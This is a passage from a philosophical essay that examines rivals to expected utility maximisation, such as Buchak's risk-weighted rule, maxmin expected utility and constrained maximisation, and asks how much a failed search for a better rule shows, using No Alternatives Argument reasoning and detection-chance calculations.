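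The dealer then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, Rhoda has a million less the fee, whereas the gamble would have paid her the whole million. If it isn't, she must choose between her million and 10 chances in 11 of winning $5 million. She prefers the gamble, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she pays the fee again to get it back. Either way, she ends up with what the gamble would have paid her, less one fee or two. A maximiser avoids this because independence makes their preferences before and after the announcement agree.

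An obvious reply is that Rhoda should anticipate this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes myopic agents, who treat each choice as their only one, from sophisticated agents, who predict their later choices and work backwards. A sophisticated Rhoda knows that she would swap back and that the first fee would therefore buy her nothing, so she keeps the gamble.

Rhoda can lose in a different way if she foresees her later choices. Suppose she is about to choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble. The dealer offers her a present worth 0.005 in utility if she agrees to hear first whether the number is above 11. She knows that if it is not, she will gamble. Accepting therefore amounts to taking the mixed gamble with 0.005 added, worth 0.9951 to her, so she refuses and takes the sure million. But she could have accepted the present and then taken the million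 whatever she heard, which would have given her 1.005 on every ticket. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that Buchak's theory can in this way lead people to adopt a plan when another available plan has a better outcome in every possible state.

Buchak replies that the better plan may not be available to Rhoda. A sophisticated agent treats her later choices as facts to predict, much as she would treat someone else's. She cannot choose at one moment both to accept the gift and to turn down the gamble afterwards, because her later self will make the second decision and will decide otherwise. Briggs answers that the plan is available because Rhoda can take each step when its time comes. Buchak compares the case to two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another possible one.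 On the standard view, they are unfortunate, but neither is irrational.

If we instead treat Rhoda as a single agent over time, she can choose resolutely, which means making a plan and keeping to it. She then accepts the present, takes the million and loses nothing. Briggs does not challenge this defence. But a resolute Rhoda who hears that the number is 11 or lower must take a million when she would now rather gamble, while a sophisticated Rhoda must turn down a present and free information, a dilemma that maximisers never face. How much this counts against Buchak's rule depends on whether a person at different times is more like one agent or several, and people can disagree about that even if they agree about everything in the Allais choices.

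The charge is stronger against some departures from the axioms than others. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends money-pump arguments against replies that appeal to foresight and resoluteness. He finds compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, he adds that defending different versions of independence requires different assumptions. Anyone who calls a rival rule irrational for violating independence therefore has to say which version they mean and how they think agents make their later choices.

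The rule has another drawback, which doesn't depend on a series of choices. Take two bets on a fair coin, one that yields 100 units of utility on heads and one that yields 100 on tails. A maximiser values each bet at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of each error, the maximiser's total is 50² + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's is 75² + 25² = 6,250. Richard Pettigrew, who devised this argument, concludes that Rhoda's valuations are less accurate however the coin lands. Buchak answers that we value options to rank them as means to our ends, not to forecast what they will yield. But she accepts that anyone who adopts her theory must give up the idea that agents try to estimate their options' values accurately in this sense.

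### Maxmin expected utility

Buchak's rule needs a definite probability for each outcome. Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to lack one. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball, and each of the following bets pays $100 on the colours named:

| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
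| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. If they had a single probability for each colour, the first preference would mean that red was more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets of the second pair.

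Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution and judges the option by the lowest result. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the lowest results are the figures in the last column, and ranking the options by them gives the common preferences in both choices.

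The rule can look too pessimistic, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less pessimistic version that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest results. With a weight of one quarter on the highest, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1/2. This version still allows the common preferences. It also still conflicts with the sure-thing principle, because the bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow, and changing both to win on yellow produces the other pair of bets and reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with an option whose result is certain.

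A dealer can exploit this agent too. Suppose her utility rises evenly with money and she holds the bet on red or yellow. She pays $10 to exchange it for the bet on black or yellow, because that raises its lowest expected payoff from about $33 to about $67. The dealer draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins $100, but she would have won that with her original bet and has lost the fee. If it is not, she can win only with black, and the urn may never have contained a black ball. The chance of red is now at least 1/3, since the urn has 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones. She therefore pays another $10 to exchange black for red, and ends up with her original bet less $10 or $20. If she foresees these trades, she will refuse free information about whether the ball is yellow, even when it comes with $30 in cash.

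Her defenders can appeal to resolute choice, as Rhoda's can. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out another defence, which is to choose the set of probability distributions so that such reversals cannot happen. Here the set must combine every possible probability of yellow with every possible division of the remaining probability between red and black. It must then include a distribution that gives yellow and black no chance, so the lowest value of the bet on black or yellow falls to zero. The agent now prefers red or yellow from the beginning, and her choices no longer reverse, which protects her from the dealer. But most people prefer black or yellow, and the rule was attractive because it fitted that judgement. She also has to allow for an urn in which every ball is red, although she knows that only 30 are.

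### Rules that change how options are compared

Someone who rejects completeness may have no preference between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, and still have none after the army offers slightly higher pay. One rule, maximality, allows them to choose any option unless they definitely prefer another available one. It would allow them to exchange the better-paid army career for the priesthood, and later the priesthood for the army career at the lower pay. A defender can say that the rule permits these exchanges without requiring them, and that someone who remembers the first offer can refuse the second exchange. But then what the person may do depends on what they once turned down as well as on their current options.

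A smaller rival, proposed in Robert's *Expected comparative utility theory* (2023), compares each option, in each state, with the best of the *other* options in that state, and averages the differences. Robert describes someone choosing what to take on a walk, with an even chance of sun or rain. A poncho and rain boots have a utility of 2 in the sun and 10 in the rain, an umbrella and rain boots have 5 and 8, and running shoes with no rain gear have 10 and 2. Of the two other options, one has 6 and 6 and the other has 8 and 4. Maximisation selects the umbrella and boots, with an expected utility of 6.5. Robert's rule selects either the poncho and boots or the running shoes, each with an expected utility of only 6.

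Robert's rule always agrees with maximisation when there are only two options. A walker who took the poncho from the full list would therefore prefer the umbrella if the other three options were removed, and would pay to switch, even though the umbrella was free a moment earlier. Robert has a conceptual argument for the rule, but anyone who accepts the rule must let the choice between two options depend on what else was on the list.

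Mark Colyvan's relative expected utility is easier to accept. It takes the difference in utility between two options in each state, weights it by the state's probability, and adds up the results. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and you receive 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. The expected utility is infinite, because each possible length of the game contributes 1. The Petrograd game pays one unit more in every case. Its expected utility is also infinite, so maximisation does not rank it higher, but Colyvan's rule gives it an advantage of exactly 1. When there are finitely many states, his rule agrees with maximisation. It may well count as a better rule already found, though a defender of maximisation would probably call it an extension of maximisation.

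### Newcomb's problem

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who puts $1 million in the closed box only if she expects you to leave the open one with its $1,000, is right 99 per cent of the time instead of 90. Given that you take one box, your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If a thousand people of each kind play, typical results are:

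| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

People who favour taking one box point to the last column. They argue that a rule whose followers are ninety times as rich must be the better rule, since the aim was to get money. People who favour causal decision theory, the version of maximisation that recommends taking both boxes, compare the figures within each of the other columns. Whether the closed box was full or empty, players who took both boxes have $1,000 more than those who took one. The averages differ because the predictor gave the two groups different boxes to choose from. David Lewis, who would have taken both, accepted that the one-boxers end up richer. He answered that the predictor had decided to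 reward irrationality, and that this was not the rule's fault.

The table shows that being the kind of person who takes one box makes you richer on average. Lewis's side can agree, since causal decision theory would recommend paying up to $979,000 for a pill that would make you a one-boxer, if you could take it before the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a decision rule by the choices it recommends once the boxes are in place or by how people who follow it fare overall. Comparing averages cannot settle that, because it already assumes the second standard.

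The table also doesn't show that something other than maximisation wins, because the richer players may be maximisers too. Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory recommends taking one box.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier developed a similar idea for ordinary dealings between people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two people can each keep or break an agreement. If both keep it, they get 3 each, and if both break it, they get 1 each. If only one breaks it, that person gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each person gets 1 more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximisers therefore both break it and get 1 each.

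Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep them too, and breaks them with everyone else. If everyone can tell which kind of maximiser they are dealing with, two constrained maximisers get a payoff of 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1.

In real life people misjudge one another. Let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximiser by mistake. The average payoffs are:

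- constrained maximiser: s(1 + 2p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)
- straightforward maximiser: s(1 + 3q) + (1 − s)

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2s), where p is the probability of mutual recognition, q is the probability of misplaced trust, and s is the share of the population that is constrained. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than twice q. In that population, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, constrained maximisers average 1.85 and the others 1.15. If q rises to 0.6, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and the others 1.9. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than six times q.

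Under realistic conditions, Gauthier's rule can beat maximisation by the maximiser's own measure, though it does not always do so. Its critics point out that the gain comes from having a certain character, or from seeming to have it. Once the other person has kept the agreement, breaking it still yields 4 instead of 3. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. His critics deny this, since people can benefit from being disposed to do something foolish, such as carrying out a ruinous threat. Their disagreement resembles those over Newcomb's problem and over whether Rhoda may keep to a plan she no longer likes.

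### Equal division of a portfolio

The last of these cases is dividing money among assets, which doesn't require predicting anyone's character. Since the 1950s, finance theory has included a method for finding the division with the best balance of average return and risk. The method requires the average return of each asset, how much each return varies and how the returns vary together. Investors have to estimate these figures from past prices. A much simpler rule is to divide the money equally.

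In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches by testing 14 versions of the optimising method, including several that correct for errors in the estimates, on seven sets of data. For each month they estimated the inputs only from earlier returns, typically those of the previous ten years, and recorded how the resulting portfolio performed. None of the 14 consistently beat equal division on return relative to risk, on the certain return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or on the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they calculated that the optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

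A small example shows how more calculation can do harm. Suppose that two funds each have an average return of 5 per cent a year and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percentage points, and that their returns are independent. After ten years, chance alone will often make one fund look better by 9 points a year. An investor who trusts that estimate puts most of the money into the lucky fund. This does not raise the expected return, and putting everything there gives a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 14 for an equal split.

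This is the clearest case of a simple rule doing as well as the usual ways of maximising, and the result could easily have been different. It does not show that equal division is better than maximisation in general. An investor who knew the true figures could always do at least as well by maximising, and equal division is no help in choosing between a career and a marriage.

### The absorption reply

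Defenders of maximisation can answer all these cases by arguing that whatever did better was itself maximisation, once we describe the choice properly. On this view, the investor was maximising after allowing for errors in the estimates, Gauthier's agent was maximising over dispositions, and Rhoda was maximising with a dislike of risk among her desires. This absorption reply sometimes corrects a real mistake, but sometimes it only protects the claim that no better rule exists.

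*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which an apparent rival to maximisation is only a rival to maximising expected money. A new company has a 20 per cent chance of repaying an investment tenfold and otherwise repays nothing, so each dollar invested returns $2 on average. Someone who puts their whole fortune into such a company ten times in a row will lose everything unless all ten succeed, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. Sensible investors don't do this, and their caution is consistent with maximisation, because the theory concerns expected utility and the reckless investor is maximising expected money. If a person's utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same, maximisation recommends investing one ninth of their wealth each time.

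The correction is fair because we can check it. We can use the investor's other choices to find out how much they value different levels of wealth, and the answer limits which choices count as maximising here, so we could discover that the investor does not maximise. The textbook's example of chess champions is similar. The claim that they maximise expected utility does not exclude any move on its own, but we have good independent evidence that they want to win and know where the pieces are.

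The reply is empty if someone invents the desire to fit the choice. Broome warned about this free redescription of outcomes, but the textbook allows it and puts no limits on what people may care about. A mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat, when she could just give it to one of them, may care about fairness, and it would be absurd to call her irrational. According to the textbook, however, von Neumann's lotteries may then no longer make sense. If part of the outcome "my daughter gets the treat" is that no chance process decided it, a lottery that leads to this outcome is logically impossible. Describing outcomes so freely therefore removes a standard way of measuring utility, and with it a standard argument for maximisation.

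Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, makes the most careful attempt to absorb Buchak's rule into orthodox theory without inventing desires. He argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method, as Buchak describes it, treats an outcome as part of the option it belongs to, and gives it a new utility that includes the agent's attitude to risk. Buchak applies the method to an option whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Under Buchak's rule, Rhoda values the option at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is also 4.14.

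Buchak objects that the new numbers do not seem to measure anything. The best outcome now has the lowest utility. If we subtract 3 from each of the original utilities, which should make no difference, the new utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome has the lowest utility again. The sum still ranks the options correctly, but the separate utilities no longer measure how much Rhoda wants each outcome. Pettigrew has shown that we can write Rhoda's choices as an expected value, but not that Buchak's rule is maximisation in the sense that was supposed to exclude the Allais pattern.

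A reply that appeals to dispositions has a different problem, which is that it may combine two decision rules. Maximising over acts and maximising over dispositions are different rules because they return different options in the same situation. A person who has already received the benefit of an agreement will break it if they maximise over acts but keep it if they maximise over dispositions. A defender may adopt either rule and accept its drawbacks. But if the defender uses dispositions to explain why cooperation succeeds, and acts to explain why breaking agreements is rational, then no single rule has done better than Gauthier's.

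The appeal to errors and computing effort works better in the portfolio case, because everyone agrees on the aim and the investor can choose between procedures. If equal division gives the best results, an investor who maximises over procedures should use it. This defends maximisation as a standard but not as a method. To calculate which procedure is best, the investor would need probabilities for how different markets behave, and those are no easier to estimate than the returns. Several of the methods that did no better than equal division were designed to allow for this uncertainty. People learned how well equal division works by trying it.

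When a defender of maximisation gives this reply, it may correct a badly posed comparison, provided the defender could have specified the aims, options and probabilities before knowing which rule would do well. If the defender is willing to adjust them afterwards in every case, no result could show that another rule is better, and "no better rule exists" becomes true by definition.

### Whether the search has failed

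Several rival rules do better than maximisation in some respect, but no known rule meets all the requirements people have wanted a decision rule to meet: fitting the common judgements about the Allais and Ellsberg problems, satisfying all the axioms, never leading to a dominated plan, and doing well among people who can predict its recommendations.

With outcomes held fixed, any rule that allows the Allais or Ellsberg pattern must break an axiom. Nobody had to search to discover this, because it follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar result that Savage proved for choices without given probabilities. Buchak's rule was certain to have this defect before she wrote it down, and so is every future rule that allows the same pattern. If a hundred more appear and each breaks independence, they will not be a hundred new pieces of evidence that no better rule exists. The theorems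 don't settle whether the defect matters. People judge that by weighing the profits a dealer could make from someone who follows the rule against their own judgements about the lotteries.

The success of Gauthier's agents depends on how well people read one another, and that of the equally divided portfolios on how noisy stock prices are. Neither result follows from the theorem, and in both cases maximisation as people usually practise it sometimes did worse.

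## How much a failed search shows

Suppose the search has failed, at least in the sense that no rival to maximisation has won general acceptance by a standard that does not prejudge the question. How strongly this counts against the existence of a better rule depends on the probability that the searchers would have found one if it existed. For a single attempt, this probability is called the detection chance, d.

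### The calculation

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a better rule exists. If one does, a single attempt misses it with probability 1 − d, and n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If none exists, every attempt fails, assuming that nobody mistakes a worse rule for a better one. So after n failures, the probability that a better rule exists is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

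Suppose the probability that a better rule exists starts at 50 per cent, and 20 attempts to find one fail. If d, the chance that a single attempt would find an existing rule, is 10 per cent, the chance that all 20 would miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the probability that a better rule exists falls to 0.12/1.12, or about 11 per cent. If d is 1 per cent, the chance that all 20 would miss it is about 0.82, and the probability falls only to about 45 per cent. It would then take about 210 failures to bring the probability down to 11 per cent.

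To find a better rule, a searcher has to look among the right kind of rules, formulate the better one, and recognise that it is better. If the chances of these are 40, 50 and 50 per cent, the detection chance is 10 per cent. If the searcher is just as good at inventing rules but has only a 5 per cent chance of recognising a better one, the detection chance is 1 per cent. A larger space of possible rules may also lower the detection chance by making it harder to look in the right place.

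Reasoning from "we have found no sign of it" to "it isn't there" is called an argument from ignorance. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work Dawid and colleagues cite, analyse such arguments with probabilities instead of dismissing them all as fallacies. Sober's principle, that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, implies that finding no sign of something is evidence against its existence if a sign would have been more likely to turn up had the thing existed. If you open the fridge and see no milk, there is probably none, but seeing no milk while the door is closed tells you nothing, because you would see none either way. Similarly, if philosophers would have rejected any new decision rule out of habit, their rejection of the rivals so far is no evidence that maximisation is the best rule.

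### Shared blind spots

The formula multiplies the chances that each attempt fails, which is correct only if the attempts are independent. If twenty boats fish a lake with the same wide-meshed net and catch no small fish, they have not made twenty independent tests for small fish.

Suppose 20 attempts to find a better rule have failed, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they share a blind spot that made them all certain to miss it. Without the blind spot, each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a better rule if one exists. The probability that all 20 would fail even though a better rule exists is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.56. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that a better rule exists should lower that probability to about 36 per cent. If they could rule out a shared blind spot, they should lower it to about 11 per cent.

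No number of further failures can bring the probability that a better rule exists below one third. A better rule may or may not exist, and the searchers may or may not have a blind spot, which gives four combinations that are equally probable at the start. Repeated failure rules out only the combination in which a better rule exists and the searchers have no blind spot. The other three remain equally probable, and a better rule exists in one of them.

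A failed search by someone without the original searchers' blind spot can lower the probability that a better rule exists, even when more failures by the original searchers would not. Suppose the probability has reached one third, and a thousand more failures by the original searchers would leave it there. Someone who certainly lacks the blind spot then makes an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of finding a better rule if there is one. If that attempt fails, the probability drops to 20 per cent.

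A blind spot is an extreme case of not knowing the detection chance. If you think that 10 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely values for it, then 20 failures should lower your confidence that a better rule exists from 50 per cent to 32 per cent. That is higher than the average of 11 and 45 per cent, the results you would get if you knew which value was right, because the failures also suggest that, if a better rule exists, the searchers probably had the lower chance of finding it.

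### The No Alternatives Argument

In the No Alternatives Argument, Dawid and colleagues allow for uncertainty about how many alternatives to a scientific theory there are. Their model has four variables:

- T is whether the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is whether scientists have failed to find an alternative.
- Y is the number of alternatives that meet the theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
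- D is the difficulty of the problem, which includes everything else that affects whether scientists succeed, such as how clever they are and what mathematics and computers they have.

Two theories count as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. If you already know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one does not change your confidence in the theory.
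2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. At a given level of difficulty, more alternatives never make failure more probable. With a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes failure less probable.
4. More alternatives never make it more probable that the theory is adequate.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives such that the smaller makes the theory more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure more likely.

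The proof that failure then supports the theory compares the possible numbers of alternatives two at a time. In each pair, the smaller number makes failure at least as probable as the larger does, and it makes adequacy at least as probable too. Failure and adequacy therefore tend to go together. With one level of difficulty, the amount by which the probability of both together exceeds the product of their separate probabilities is the sum, over all pairs i < k, of

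yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

where yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives, and tᵢ and fᵢ are the probabilities of adequacy and failure if there are. No term in the sum can be negative, and the fifth assumption ensures that at least one is positive.

For example, suppose there are either no alternatives or four, with equal probability. If there are none, the theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate and the search is certain to fail. If there are four, the theory has a 20 per cent chance of being adequate and the search has a 40 per cent chance of failing. Before the search, the theory has a 55 per cent chance of being adequate, and the failed search raises this to 70 per cent.

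### From theories to decision rules

Decision rules cannot be empirically adequate or inadequate, so we have to replace T to apply the model to them. Let Y be the number of rules that are better than maximisation by some fixed standard, and let T be the claim that there are none. Two rules count as one if they select the same option as each other in every case. Someone might also count all versions of Buchak's rule as one, since they differ only in the risk function.

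T is now certain if Y, the number of better rules, is zero and impossible otherwise, so two of the five assumptions hold by definition. Anyone who knows how many better rules exist already knows whether there are any, and a larger number never makes it more probable that there are none. The theorem then reduces to Sober's principle applied to a failed search, and the formula with (1 − d)ⁿ is a special case.

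This change also shows why van Basshuysen's objection does not carry over to decision rules. He asks why a theory should be less probable if it has a million alternatives than if it has a hundred. Dawid and colleagues answer that scientists cannot pick the true theory out of those that fit the data with perfect reliability. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories like lottery tickets, and that it would be odd to give a theory they have reasons to believe the same probability as alternatives that nobody has thought of. The objection doesn't apply to decision rules because the number of better rules determines whether T is true.

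Van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 10 per cent, five of which imply a background claim. If one of those five drops out, the probability of the background claim falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. He argues that this should count against the other four hypotheses that imply it, and calculates that each falls to about 9.9 per cent, even though it now has fewer alternatives. But the background claim became less probable only because a hypothesis dropped out, so he counts the same information twice, and his nine new probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. Counting it once gives each remaining hypothesis about 11 per cent. He is more convincing when he says that the probability of a theory given only the number of its alternatives is underspecified, since it may matter which alternatives they are.

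Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general theorem, which doesn't assume that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. For decision rules, the two are probably connected, because a demanding standard for "better" leaves fewer better rules and may also make them harder to find. But failure still favours the hypothesis that none exists, because nobody can find a rule that doesn't exist, whether the problem is easy or hard.

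The expected number of better rules can be infinite even when there are probably none. Dawid and colleagues prove that someone can be almost certain that there are few alternatives and still expect an infinite number on average. For example, you might be 99 per cent sure that there are no better rules, and divide the remaining 1 per cent among the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in proportion to 1/k². The average is then infinite, because the probabilities of large numbers shrink too slowly. A failed search can make the average finite, for instance if the chance of missing all k better rules shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

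### How strong the support is

The theorem shows that a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability, but not by how much. In an article for general readers, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the increase may be substantial or tiny. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, considers this a fatal weakness for their purpose. They wanted to explain how physicists could reasonably trust a theory that no experiment has tested, and a negligible increase would not justify that trust.

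Menon also argues that the support becomes significant only if one adjusts the starting probabilities for the different numbers of alternatives implausibly, which he calls gerrymandering. A calculation for decision rules illustrates the concern. Suppose you think that every number of better rules from 0 to 99 is equally probable, and that a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one that exists, independently of the others. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there are no better rules rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, so you should still think that a better rule probably exists. For it to reach 50 per cent, you would have to start with zero about nine times as probable as any other number.

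Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities he needs are plausible in a successful research field. This may be a good answer for particle physics, where experiments can show that theories succeed, but it is unclear what would count as success in a dispute about decision rules. There may be other reasons to single out zero as the number of better rules, since the claim that maximisation is the best rule is simple and definite in a way that "there are exactly 37 better rules" is not. But the failed search does not provide those reasons, so they need a separate defence.

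Menon also disagrees with Eva and Hartmann, who argue by analogy with the No Alternatives Argument that having no reasons for a claim can sometimes be evidence against it. Menon rejects the analogy. The calculation with d suggests one relevant difference. Someone who has never looked for a better rule may have no reason to believe in one, but they had no chance of finding it, so their not having found one is no evidence that none exists.

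Failure also supports the rival explanation, that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues calculate that it most strongly supports the highest levels of difficulty. Similarly, in the blind-spot example, the probability that no better rule exists and the probability that the searchers had a blind spot were each 50 per cent before the 20 failures. Either would guarantee failure, so the failures multiply both probabilities by the same factor and raise each to 64 per cent. If the probability that no better rule exists starts at 5 per cent instead, the same failures raise it only to about 9 per cent, while the probability of a blind spot rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Someone who starts at 5 per cent should conclude mainly that the searchers had a blind spot.

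Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, concedes that the No Alternatives Argument cannot be shown to provide significant support by itself, because scientists may not have been "diligent or clever enough" to find the alternatives. By "significant" he means that people who start with widely different probabilities would end with a high one.

Dawid's remedy is to also consider the field's track record. If earlier theories in the field also had no known alternatives, and most of them passed when scientists tested them, a shortage of alternatives would explain those successes, whereas scientists' inability to find alternatives would not. Particle physicists, for example, had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, because they saw no other way to make their theory consistent, and experimenters found it in 2012. He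 adds that no argument of this kind has been conclusive in any science.

Decision rules have no comparable record. Dawid and colleagues think that the No Alternatives Argument could in principle support a philosophical theory, but that nobody can put a number on the support, because philosophical theories have no history of empirical tests. Maximisation does have practical successes. An insurer who sets premiums by expected cost does well over thousands of policies, but this is evidence for maximisation only where its rivals agree with it. With thousands of independent policies the total cost is almost certain, so an insurer who applied Buchak's rule to the whole business would charge nearly the same.

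*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) makes a similar objection in physics about naturalness, the idea that a good theory should not depend on finely tuned numbers. It argues that the past successes a defender might cite support only a version of the idea that already had good grounds, not the version in dispute.

Dawid also counts it as support for a theory when the theory unexpectedly solves problems it was not designed for. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats his requirement that at least two of his three arguments apply together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and Wald's theorem both lead to maximisation, but their agreement is not very surprising, because Wald's theorem already assumes expected utility within each world. Dawid warns that such a connection may come from a link between the problems themselves.

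*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) accepts that unexpected explanations count only in combination with something else, and favours combining them with a proliferation of competing theories. On that view, it matters how many different rules decision theorists have produced to compete with maximisation.

### The search for a better decision rule

Counting from Allais's challenge, the modern search has lasted more than seventy years and has involved economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists. But most people who worked with the theory in that time were applying it, not looking for a replacement. Others, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory, wanted to describe how people choose, not how they should. It therefore makes more sense to count serious proposals for a better rule than to count decision theorists. Nobody seems to have counted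 these proposals, so any number is a guess.

The proposals are also far from independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rivals to four problems, and people who work on the same problem usually know one another's solutions. Buchak's rule and maxmin expected utility both begin with utilities for the outcomes and then change how the agent combines them. Their critics use similar tests, such as whether a dealer can profit from the agent through a series of trades. Twenty proposals might therefore amount to only five independent attempts. Starting from 50 per cent, the probability that a better rule exists would then be as follows:

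| Independent attempts | Detection chance | If no shared blind spot is possible | With a 50 per cent chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 30% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 10% | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 1% | 49% | 49% |

Only two of these combinations bring the probability below one third. In both, there is no chance of a shared blind spot, and there are either many independent attempts or a high chance of detection.

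The detection chance is arguably fairly high. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025), which applies the No Alternatives Argument to theories of gravity, points out that such reasoning relies on exploring and constraining the space of possible theories. Decision theorists have unusually good constraints, because they can drop the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem one at a time and see what becomes possible. They have done this with completeness, continuity and independence.

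*Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) argues that consistency requirements can eliminate some scientific theories before anyone has thought of them. The axioms can do the same for decision rules, but only for people who accept them. Someone who doubts independence, for example, still has to examine future rules that violate it. Even knowing which axiom to drop leaves many possible rules, because an axiom can be violated in many ways. The theorem is also little help in assessing procedures for agents with limited computing power, which may be worth using even if the preferences they produce don't satisfy the axioms.

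History gives some reason to expect searches to miss alternatives. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues that past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their favourite theories, and that present scientists are probably no better. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* summarises his view as the claim that our best fundamental theories very likely have alternatives that are at least as plausible and that nobody has conceived. Mizrahi contends that if this argument is sound, a parallel one applies to philosophy, where thinkers have failed to anticipate objections. Unforeseen objections could count for or against maximisation, since they might be to maximisation itself or to the reasons people now give for rejecting its rivals.

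One reply to Stanford is that many of those past scientists were not looking for alternatives, so their record is weak evidence about people who are. The inventors of rival decision rules were certainly looking, but a group can search hard and still share its assumptions. Cabrera notes in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that some critics, including Lee Smolin, attribute string theory's dominance in physics to groupthink. A similar worry in decision theory is that nearly everyone learns to describe a choice as a table of options, states and outcomes, and a better rule might need a different description.

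Some researchers, such as Gauthier and DeMiguel et al., have worked outside this tradition. Their partial successes are a reason not to assume that the more traditional searches covered every possible rule.

A better rule may be harder to get accepted than to discover. Philosophical theories rarely win general acceptance, whatever their merits, and largely the same readers judge each new decision rule. Suppose that a better rule, if it existed, would have had an 80 per cent chance of being proposed by now and, once proposed, a 25 per cent chance of winning general acceptance. The chance that it would still lack general acceptance is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 80 per cent. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that a better rule exists should therefore lower that probability only to 44 per cent. Even if a better rule were certain to have been proposed, the probability would fall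 only to 43 per cent.

A fair calculation would also include any near misses and the failure to prove that no better rule exists by the open standards, which is some evidence that one does. But we know so little about the detection chance that the starting probability matters more than these refinements. If there were five independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of detection, and a 50 per cent chance of a shared blind spot, someone who began 95 per cent sure that a better rule exists should still be 94 per cent sure, and someone who began at 5 per cent should now be at 4 per cent.

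## Failed searches that ended in a proof: Arrow's theorem and the halting problem

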